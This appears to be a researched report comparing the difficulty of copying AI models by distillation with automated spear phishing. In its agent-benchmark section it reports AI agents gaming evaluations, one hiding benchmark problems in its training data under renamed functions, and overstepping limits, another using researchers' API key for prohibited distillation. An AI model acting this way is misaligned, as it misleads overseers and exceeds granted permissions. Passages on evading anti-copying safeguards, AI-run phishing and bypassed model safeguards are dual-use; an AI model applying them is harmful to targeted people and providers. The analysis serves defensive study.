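Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that means the share of legitimate requests it blocks, it would block fewer than 1,000 in every million. Because Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, customers may also have to pay for requests blocked by mistake. Researchers who study how models reason seem likely to have requests wrongly blocked more often than most.

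Mistakes are harder to correct when customers don't know about them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in its documentation that the model would detect requests about developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. This rule was aimed at AI development in general, not specifically at distillation. After an outcry recounted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible.

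In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. It concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The same problem applies to defences against copying.

### Copiers who go elsewhere

A copier who finds one model too hard to copy can try another. Anthropic says Zhipu did this while developing its GLM-5.3 model. According to CNN Chile, Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5, found that the safeguards were spoiling its attempts, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another laboratory.

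IBTimes UK relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The report's unnamed sources said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Nobody has published technical evidence, and neither the two companies nor OpenAI had confirmed the account when IBTimes UK published it.

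If the account is true, copying fell less overall than it did at Anthropic. The move would still have raised the copiers' costs, since GPT-6 Astra's list prices are two and a half times those of Opus 5.5. Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud platforms to strengthen their defences too, because copiers spread their traffic among them. Even if they all did, copiers could still use open-weight models as teachers, though the best of those are somewhat weaker.

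## Why automated phishing is easier to take up

When someone ignores a phishing email, the phisher loses a few cents and can write to someone else, whereas a copier loses access to answers they still need if the provider closes their accounts.

Automated phishing has four stages. A program searches the web for facts about a person, such as their job and current projects. A language model uses these facts to write a message, usually with a link. The program sends the message, then either records who clicks the link or has the model answer replies. Security researchers call messages aimed at a particular person "spear phishing". Before language models, spear phishing took too much work to use on thousands of people.

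### Two trials that counted clicks

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), by Fred Heiding and colleagues, reports the best-known trial. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers around university campuses and university mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the control group, which got an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct first. The automated tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and researched the wrong person in 4% of cases. Each automated email cost about four cents. Doing the same work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target.

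Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changed a group's result by about four percentage points. The participants had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easier to find online. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person, so the tie doesn't show that AI matched the best experts can do.

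*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the earlier trial and reports the same 101 participants, so it isn't a second trial. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* repeats a security company's claim that AI-generated phishing has a 54% click rate and standard phishing 12%. Those are the exact figures from this small trial, presented as if they described phishing in general.

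A much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), found lower click rates among 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers started with only email addresses and used small language models that anyone can download.

| Message | People it reached | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, automated | 3,177 | 10.4% |
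| Personalised, written by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives the first rate as 10.0%, because it divides those clicks by the number of messages sent and not by the number delivered.)

The paper's conclusion that personalisation almost tripled the click rate probably overstates the effect. Everyone who got a personalised message had information about themselves online, while most of those who got a generic one didn't. The researchers also sent generic messages to about 600 people who did have such information. Roughly 5% clicked when a person had written the message, and roughly 7% when a model had. Among similar people, then, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

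The handwritten messages did more than twice as well as the automated ones, but a senior researcher with phishing expertise spent seven minutes on each. The software produced 4,010 messages in about 50 hours on one graphics card, for less than three cents each. About 6% of the people with the longest online profiles clicked on its messages, compared with 12% to 13% of the others. The models paraphrased long profiles more heavily, which left fewer personal details in the messages.

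The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the messages through, which could have raised the rates, although the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages when the researchers tested it. Larger commercial models might have done better, since ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side test.

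Both trials stopped at the click, so they didn't measure how many people would have given up a password or sent money, and the AI didn't have to handle replies. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) covers even less of the process, because its participants only rated emails. They found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personalised the emails seemed.

### What the crime figures add

Crime statistics record real losses, but they don't separate automated phishing from other fraud. According to dpa-AFX's *Cyber-enabled Crimes Defrauded Americans Of $21 Bln* (2026), the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025. Of these, 22,364 involved AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. The AI complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses given in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

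Most of the AI-linked losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Just over $30 million came from schemes that use fake business emails or cloned voices to get companies to pay. The FBI says the AI figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI.

Phishing complaints have fallen. Heiding and colleagues put them at about 300,000 in 2023, and Help Net Security reports 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing for 2025. People may be reporting the money they lost under another heading, or may no longer bother to report suspicious emails. But the fall makes it hard to argue from complaints alone that automation has made phishing far more common.

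### Building a phishing tool or buying one

Heiding and colleagues estimated that building their automated phishing tool took 260 hours, worth $16,120 at a machine-learning engineer's wages. The earlier budget for copying a chatbot's skill with 100,000 answers included only 160 hours of an engineer's time. The labour needed to build the first phishing tool therefore doesn't explain why phishing is easier to take up.

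The tool also needs many targets before it pays for itself. The researchers assumed that each successful attack brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate they borrowed from ordinary online marketing. For someone who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage, the tool breaks even at 10,213 targets if 54% of them click. If only 10.4% click, as at the German university, and nothing else changes, it breaks even at about 84,000. Both break-even points are probably too low, because the calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

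A phisher can avoid most of this work by buying a ready-made service. In Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026), John Wilson, a threat researcher at the security company Fortra, says that sellers offer message templates, website hosting and software that defeats extra login checks, all for "pocket change", and that the buyer can then run a campaign with a few clicks. In *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, O'Neill and Heiding (2025) estimate that automation can also cut the cost of spear phishing by up to 99% at scale.

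Copiers can also buy or download many of the parts they need, but they still have to collect answers for the skill they want, train on them and test whether the copy works. A phishing kit does a larger share of the job because one kit works on many victims, whereas prompts for copying a programming assistant are of little use for copying a medical classifier.

### The five measures side by side

How copying a model compares with automated phishing depends heavily on what the copier wants, so the table separates an easy copying project from a harder one. The copying costs come from the earlier experiments and budgets, and the entries marked "probably" are judgements.

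| Measure | Automated phishing | Copying a narrow classifier with no query limits | Copying one broad skill from a leading chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Very little with a bought kit, considerable programming without one | Programming and some experience of training models | Experience of fine-tuning language models and expert knowledge of the subject |
| Money | 3 to 5 cents per message, plus any kit | $6 for 60,000 queries at Amazon's 2016 price | About $6,000, or $30,000 with wages |
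| Compute | 50 hours on one graphics card for 4,010 messages, or none if someone else runs the model | Probably a few hours on one graphics card | About 500 GPU-hours |
| Elapsed time | Probably days | Probably days | Weeks or months |
| Chance that someone stops it | High at one organisation once an employee reports the message, but the phisher can move on | Low unless the owner notices | High where the provider looks for copying |

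Money and compute are smaller obstacles than one might expect. Copying a narrow classifier can cost less than running a modest phishing campaign, and many criminals could afford $6,000. Large copying campaigns cost far more, but a beginner wouldn't start with one.

The skill gap is wider, partly because a phisher can tell whether a message worked by whether the target clicks. A copier has to put together test questions and judge the answers, and a fluent copy can easily mislead people, as it did the crowd workers who rated ChatGPT imitations in 2023. A phisher with a kit can also succeed without understanding why one message worked better than another, while a copier whose training run fails has to find the cause.

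O'Neill and Heiding point out that deception can work without being precise. A phishing message only has to be believable, while breaking into a computer may require one exact password. This helps explain why language models were good at phishing before they were good at other kinds of attack. The contrast between phishing and copying a model is weaker, because a copy can be useful even if some of its answers are wrong. It is strongest when the goal is to recover the model's exact parameters, since small errors in one layer can ruin the next.

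### Small payments and one large one

The biggest difference between the two activities is when they pay. Suppose a phisher sends $n$ messages, each costing $c$. A share $p$ of people click, a share $q$ of those clicks lead to a payment, and each payment is worth $m$. The expected profit, not counting the cost of the tool, is

$$n(pqm - c).$$

With a click rate of 10.4%, the 2.35% conversion rate and $136 per payment, 4,010 messages like the automated ones at the German university would bring in about ten payments worth $1,300 in total. They would cost about $120 to produce and, by Heiding and colleagues' estimate of a cent per message, $40 to send. A phisher who was stopped after a quarter of the messages would on average have earned about a quarter of the money, and could use the same tool on other people.

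For a copier, let $V$ be the value of a working copy, $s$ the probability of finishing one, and $C$ the expected cost of queries, training and testing. The expected profit is

$$sV - C.$$

A copier who loses access after a quarter of the queries has paid for those queries but earned nothing. To get any value, they have to train on the partial dataset or start again with another model. They also have to pay for training and testing before they know whether they will have anything to sell or use.

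The contrast is smaller when a small dataset is enough, as it was for the film-review classifier and s1. Someone interrupted while collecting data may then already have enough for a useful copy, but they still have to train and test it to find out.

The phisher can also choose victims more freely. Someone who wants money can write to any of millions of people, and often doesn't care who pays. A copier who wants a private version of a particular spam filter can't copy a different company's filter instead. Someone who wants any good programming model has more options, but many of them are free models that make copying unnecessary.

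### Who phishes, who copies and what they want

Threat reports show different groups using AI for the two purposes. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-backed hackers from Iran, North Korea, China and Russia using Gemini in late 2025. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target to engage. A North Korean group that posed as corporate recruiters used it to research defence companies and the salaries for particular jobs. Google also describes hackers using language models to hold several rounds of conversation with a victim before sending anything malicious, a stage the two trials left out.

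Some groups have automated much more. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation that had AI set up its phishing infrastructure, send the messages and watch for successful break-ins. The human operator mostly stepped in to refine the instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including government ministries and defence companies, but didn't say how many phishing messages succeeded. Those that Anthropic and Google have caught copying models were mainly companies and researchers.

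This is weak evidence that criminals and spies find copying too hard, because many of them probably have no use for a copy. A phisher needs a model that can write convincing emails, and the German trial shows that small, free ones can do this. Someone who stole a copy would have to pay to run it, and it might be worse than a model they could have downloaded. A company that sells AI has much more to gain from copying a competitor's better model.

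Google's report describes criminals who did without a copy. The sellers of Xanthorox, an AI service for criminals, advertised it as an independent model, but it relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. The sellers chose to use these models even though a copy would have made the advertising true and freed the service from providers that could cut it off.

State hackers' behavior is also poor evidence that copying is difficult. A government that can fund a long espionage campaign can hire people who know how to train models. If these groups wanted copies but found them too hard to make, there would probably be signs of failed attempts, but Google saw none from the groups it tracked in 2025. Google may have missed small projects that looked like ordinary use, but lack of interest fits the evidence at least as well as lack of ability.

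The number of phishers and copiers is therefore a poor measure of how hard each activity is. But demand does affect difficulty indirectly. Sellers make phishing kits because many criminals will buy them, and the kits let less skilled criminals take part. Few criminals want to copy models, so sellers have little reason to build an equally simple product for them, and anyone who wants a copy has to do more of the work themselves.

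### What expert ratings say

RAND's "Low-Moderate" difficulty rating for model extraction is the best evidence that copying is already accessible. RAND says extraction is harder when a model's outputs are complex, as with a model that controls a machine, but still feasible with modern methods. But it calls the attack relatively easy only where safeguards are absent, and the leading chatbots now have several. RAND's guide also covers only attacks on AI systems, so it has no phishing rating for comparison, and copying can deserve a fairly low difficulty rating and still be harder than phishing.

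A survey from before the chatbot boom does score both. Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, asked 22 experts about 33 ways in which attackers could use AI against organisations. Half of the experts worked in universities and half in companies or government. For each method, they rated four things from 1 to 7: the attacker's profit $P$, how achievable it was $A$, how easily defenders could defeat it $D$, and the harm it would do $H$. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated a threat score:

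$$T = H \times \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(P + A)}{D}.$$

Theft of AI models came third, behind impersonation and spear phishing, and phishing campaigns came sixth. The researchers said the top three scored high partly because they were easy to achieve. They also noted that attackers didn't need to be machine-learning experts, because free software existed for many attacks on AI models.

This does count against the view that copying is much harder than phishing, but an attack can have a high threat score without being easy. Suppose experts give model theft 0.7 for profit, 0.5 for achievability, 0.4 for defeatability and 0.8 for harm, and give phishing campaigns 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Model theft then has a threat score of 1.2. Phishing campaigns are far more achievable but score only 0.85, because defenders can defeat them more easily. In the real survey, the experts also thought phishing campaigns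 relatively easy to defeat.

The model theft category was also broader than copying through answers, since it included attacks that read a model from signals given off by its hardware. The survey had 22 respondents, and the researchers put the margin of error at about 20%, so small differences in rank don't mean much. When the team later surveyed 35 experts, phishing campaigns rose to third place and model theft fell to eighth.

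A better test would be to give both tasks to the same beginners, with the same budget and deadline, and count how many succeed at each. The phishing targets could be volunteers, as in existing trials. Without such a test, the claim that phishing is easier to take up rests on comparing studies with different participants and measures of success.

### Where the ordering reverses

The comparison changes if the phisher has to get into one well-defended organisation and the copier can choose an unprotected model. Some organisations get better at resisting phishing. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) describes simulated attacks on 123,692 employees at 648 organisations, run by the training company Pistachio. Between the six-month and twelve-month stages, clicks fell by 27% and the number of people who gave up their login details fell by 41%.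 The groups of employees at the two stages only partly overlapped, so training may not explain the whole difference. The security company Kaspersky claims that regular training and simulated attacks reduce the share of susceptible employees from 60% to between 5% and 7%, according to TechRadar's *Watch out — these are the phishing scams*. Both companies have an interest in showing that training works.

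Training alone doesn't prevent every click on a phishing message. If each of 100 employees has a 5% chance of clicking, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 99%. But employees can also report the message. In Fortra's data on 13.9 million simulated messages, bank employees reported about 31% of them, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, the chance that none of the first ten recipients reports a message is about 2%. Once someone reports it, security staff can remove the message from other inboxes, if they act before someone clicks.

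A well-defended organisation also limits what an attacker gains when an employee clicks. Czybik and colleagues recommend restricting what each account can reach, separating parts of the network and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Some phishing kits get past the second proof, so an organisation can't rely on that alone. If the other measures hold, the attacker may have to find weaknesses in several systems after fooling an employee. The Russian group that Anthropic described used AI for much of the work, but it also used its own malware and a platform for stealing email, so its operation involved far more than buying a kit and sending messages to strangers.

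Copying a narrow classifier can be much simpler. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues made their simplest copies in minutes, for a few cents. Copying a modern image classifier takes more queries and some training, but a programmer with relevant experience could probably do it in a few days if the owner set no limits. They would find this easier than getting valuable data out of a well-defended bank. Copying would no longer be easy if the owner allowed only 100 queries, as some owners in the earlier survey of deployed models did.

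Copying a model can also be easier than automated phishing when the phisher has only a few possible victims and no ready-made kit. Someone who wants to deceive 50 particular people would lose money by spending 260 hours on a tool. They could write the messages by hand, which took the German researchers seven minutes per message, but that wouldn't be automated phishing. An experienced machine-learning engineer might copy a small classifier in less time than it takes to build a phishing system from scratch.

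Which of the two people take up also depends on what they are willing to do. Phishing for money or passwords is a crime almost everywhere, while copying a model may only break a provider's terms of service. A machine-learning student or a software company may already have the skills to copy a model and see little risk in trying. To run a phishing campaign, they would have to deceive victims and find a way to collect the money without getting caught. For them, copying can be easier to take up even when it requires more technical work.

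## How better tools could change the assessment

Wages made up about 80% of the $30,200 budget for copying one broad skill from a leading chatbot. A tool that did the engineer's work would therefore cut the cost more than any fall in the price of queries or machines could.

### Agents that run the training

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. For each task, an agent got a base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It had to find or write the training data, choose a method, write the code from scratch and submit a trained model, all without human help. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test questions or submitting a model other than the one it was given to train. Each agent faced 28 tasks, which paired each of four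 base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven benchmarks.

The human standard was the official version of each model, which its developer had trained to follow instructions. The table compares these official versions with the work of Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent when the paper came out in March 2026. The "easier prompt" column is for base models with no further training, which were given a few solved examples and no chat formatting.

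| Average score (%) | Untrained | Untrained, easier prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (using software tools) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven benchmarks | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

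Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average, but it beat the easier prompt by a wide margin only in function calling. Much of its training probably just taught the models to put answers in the expected form. Rank and colleagues think agents can reach about 30% fairly easily this way, but that approaching 50% probably requires distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or some new method.

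Agents beat the models' developers on a few individual benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model to score 89% on function calling, while Google's official version scores 67%. The agent had to train only that one skill, while Google was building a general-purpose model, but people copying a model often want only one skill too.

The agents could also find and fix some faults, one of the harder skills for a copier to learn. Opus 4.5 started one programming task by training a model on 203,178 examples, but the run timed out after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. When the new model wouldn't load, the agent worked out which file was missing and downloaded it. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, the model solved 37% of the problems, up from none in a short initial test. The agent's API fees came to $4.62, and the GPU cost up to $30.

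But a copier can't trust an agent's report that the copy is good without checking it. Opus 4.6 was the best agent and also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations flagged in 84 runs. It once put benchmark problems into the training data and changed the function names, which hid where the problems came from. A copier who didn't notice this would think the copy was much better than it was. In another run, after hours of failed attempts, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used the researchers' API key to have GPT-4o mini write training examples. Its instructions prohibited this form of distillation, and nobody had suggested it.

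These scores are from early 2026, and agents were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before the paper, scored only 9.9%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several newer tools that raise scores by giving the agent more structure. DataMaster, for example, keeps a tree of the ways it has tried to prepare the data, and AutoTrainess divides the job into planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping. RSI-Dojo produces practice tasks that a model can use to learn post-training. Some of this work uses open models instead of closed ones. *TrainExplorer* (2026), for example, compares several methods with GLM-5.2 as the agent.

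### Newer tests of research ability

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. Its eight tasks include fine-tuning models and selecting training data. The model under test describes an experiment, another agent programs and runs it, and the first model reads the results and decides what to try next. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to plan experiments with the same programming agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

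Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those experts, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled much more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

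The models were still worse than the experts at telling real results from chance variation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical training runs, and ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A copier's agent with the same habit could spend days pursuing chance differences between copies.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails it half the time. This length doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some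 abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

Agents still fail at many research tasks at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of those that would take a person four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

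Agents can also help a copier without replacing them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using Opus 4.6 did in eight, and the two models were released only about four months apart. The pilot used a single task, so the speed-up may not apply to the rest of a copier's work.

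### What this means for copying a particular model

No agent in these tests had to copy a given model. The agents didn't have to choose queries within a budget, work around hidden reasoning or cope with a provider that closes accounts. The results are therefore better evidence of how well agents could train the copy than of how well they could collect answers for it.

Better tools are most relevant to copying narrow classifiers, because the copier can measure success automatically and AI models do best at work with a clear score. An agent can hold back some of the target's answers, train a copy on the rest and count how often the copy agrees with the held-back answers. It can then repeat this overnight without anyone judging the results.

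Copying a chatbot's broad skills is more like a variant of TasteVal in which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method. On four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figure may understate the model's relative efficiency. Opus 5.0 sensibly built its own tests from public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. A copier's agent would have to do the same, and METR's result suggests that people should check the tests it designs.

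AI models are also weak at judging which research ideas are worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Choosing how to copy a model is a more routine decision than choosing a safety project, so models may do better at it.

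If ten agent runs at $282 each replaced three of the engineer's four weeks and all of the separately rented training, the earlier budget would fall from $30,200 to roughly $19,300. That total includes $2,820 for the agent runs, $4,000 for the engineer's remaining week, $4,200 for the target's answers and $8,300 for the expert's checking, which would become the largest expense.

### Managed training and stronger base models

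A managed fine-tuning service takes a customer's file of examples, trains a base model on its own machines and provides access to the trained model. The customer doesn't have to rent GPUs, install software or split a model across several chips. This helps most when the customer has never run a training job. It saves an experienced copier little money, since training was only $1,700 of the original budget. The customer still has to judge whether the examples are worth training on, and the company running the service can see the data and refuse the job.

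Stronger base models reduce the number of answers a copier needs, as s1 showed in mathematics, and future base models will already contain more of the knowledge in other subjects. But a spammer can't use them to learn which messages a particular filter wrongly lets through.

Better open models also give people less reason to copy a closed one. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own Inkling model.

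### Cheaper tokens

The price of a given level of performance has been halving about every four months, according to the Morningstar estimate given earlier. If that continues, answers as good as the ones Opus 5.5 now writes for $4,200 will cost about $525 a year from now. The blogger thezvi gives an example from one company in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, where he describes how Anthropic presented Opus 5 as a way to get most of Fable 5's performance at half the price per token.

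A copier who always wants answers from the newest and most capable model won't save nearly as much. Even free answers would have cut the original budget by only 14%. Cheaper tokens matter more for large campaigns. At an eighth of the price, 151 million exchanges of the same length would cost about $1 million instead of $7.9 million, which many more companies could afford.

### Ready-made sets of answers

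A copier can avoid most of the waiting by using answers that someone else has collected. Researchers have published large sets of reasoning traces from open models, and recorded conversations with closed models are also for sale. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes Chinese resellers who sell model developers logs of their customers' requests and the models' replies. The income helps pay for the resellers' steep discounts, and many of the conversations come from customers who have no interest in copying a model.

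Tom's Hardware points out that this is hard for providers to stop because the people who wrote the prompts were using the model for ordinary purposes. A detector that looks for thousands of similar prompts therefore finds little.

Recorded conversations have drawbacks as training data, though. The buyer gets answers only to what other people asked, and can't ask follow-up questions where the copy is weak. The logs don't contain reasoning that the provider withheld, and they may include personal or confidential information. Uren also reports that some resellers charge for a leading model while secretly passing requests to a cheaper one, so some of the answers may come from the wrong model. Logs of chatbot conversations are useless to someone who wants to copy a specific filter or medical classifier.

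### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In China, the steps of distillation have already become ordinary jobs and products. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies have developed software that automates the process, and specialist workers prepare training material for smaller Chinese models.

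Several of the projects were small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,750 examples in Chinese and English, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. GPT-4o was almost two years old by then, so someone who wants to copy one skill may not need to copy it from the latest model.

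Reuters says that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models. This is consistent with the experiments on narrow and broad imitation, though it isn't an experimental result itself. The documents are better evidence that many organisations distil models than of how good the results are. Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

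Demand for distillation may grow because the Chinese government wants smaller models in factories. A policy package that eight agencies published in January supports training, fine-tuning and distillation for industry, though Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can pay once for an American model to solve a difficult problem, then train on the answer repeatedly.

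### Forces that make copying harder

Better tools can't recover information that the target model never returned. If a provider withholds its model's reasoning, an agent can sort and clean the answers more quickly, but the copier still has to do without reasoning traces or get them from another model. Anthropic reported a 90% to 99% fall in harvested data, which suggests that safeguards can, at least for a while, add to the work of copying faster than tools reduce it.

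Providers can also restrict who uses their most capable models. Uren thinks the short-lived US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models would probably have prevented Chinese distillation of them. But the controls would have done this only by preventing practically everyone from using the models.

A less drastic option is to sell a weaker model widely and guard the stronger one more closely. According to thezvi, Opus 5 is about as capable as Fable for most everyday tasks and refuses fewer requests, but it lacks Fable's ability to combine several unrelated software weaknesses into one attack. A copier could therefore learn a great deal about ordinary programming from Opus 5, but not how to build such attacks.

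Copies may also go out of date sooner. METR found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports. If so, a copy four months behind is as far behind as one eight months behind would have been before the speedup. The evidence is hard to assess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

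Copiers have coding agents too, but they probably can't use them on the same scale. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, one researcher would use up the $30,200 copying budget in 13 days.

### Easier to copy, and easier to phish

Agents can also do much of the work of phishing, as they did for the Russian espionage group that Anthropic described. Copying a model can therefore become much easier and still be harder than phishing.

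Suppose agents take over 90% of the programming in both activities, but an expert still has to check the copy's answers. Using the earlier estimates, the hours of skilled human work would change as follows:

| Project | Hours now | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Building an automated phishing tool | 260 | 26 |
| Copying a chatbot's skill: engineer | 160 | 16 |
| Copying a chatbot's skill: expert checking | 83 | 83 |
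| **Copying a chatbot's skill: total** | **243** | **99** |

Building the phishing tool currently takes slightly more work than making the copy. With agents, making the copy would take less than half as much work as it does now, but almost four times as much as building the phishing tool with agents. A phisher who buys a ready-made kit needs almost none of these hours, with or without agents.

The result depends on the assumption about checking. Programs can often be checked by running them, so someone copying a model's programming skill might also cut the expert's work by 90%. Copying would then take about 24 hours, slightly less than building the phishing tool. Copying is therefore most likely to become as easy as phishing where software can check the answers. Better spam filters could narrow the gap further by making phishing harder.

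### Three possible outcomes

The following are forecasts, and more than one of them could come true.

Copying narrow classifiers will likely become routine within a year or two where owners allow thousands of queries. The clearest sign would be an agent that regularly makes faithful copies of unfamiliar classifiers without help, given only access and a query budget. A trial in which most beginners succeeded with an agent's help would also be strong evidence. Signs outside the laboratory might include owners of small models starting to limit queries, or security companies finding spammers who test messages on private copies of filters. The forecast would look wrong if agents kept failing because they couldn't find suitable inputs.

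**Broad copies will probably remain the work of well-funded laboratories for at least the next year or two**, because they need many kinds of data, extensive reinforcement learning and people who can judge the results. One sign of this would be that small teams' copies continue to do well on the skill they were trained for and poorly on others. Providers' reports would be weaker evidence, because they overrepresent large campaigns. A small team could disprove the forecast by spending less than, say, $100,000 to match a recent leading chatbot on a wide range of tests that the team hadn't chosen, including tests of factual knowledge. The team would also have to show that its base model couldn't already do this.

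**Sellers could offer copying as a service.** A customer would name a target model and describe the skill to copy, and the seller would deliver a finished copy for a fixed price. This is plausible within a few years because software, specialist workers and recorded conversations are already available separately, but it is less certain than routine narrow copying. The first customers would more likely be manufacturers that want a small, cheap model than criminals, who have little use for one. Signs would include advertised prices for copies of named models, customers with no machine-learning staff, and reports in which providers accuse the sellers rather than the laboratories that use the copies.

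This third outcome would change the assessment most, because the buyer would need little more skill than someone who buys a phishing kit. Free models may already have a similar effect. If the US agencies are right that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, anyone who downloads K3 gets some of the benefit of that copying without querying Fable.
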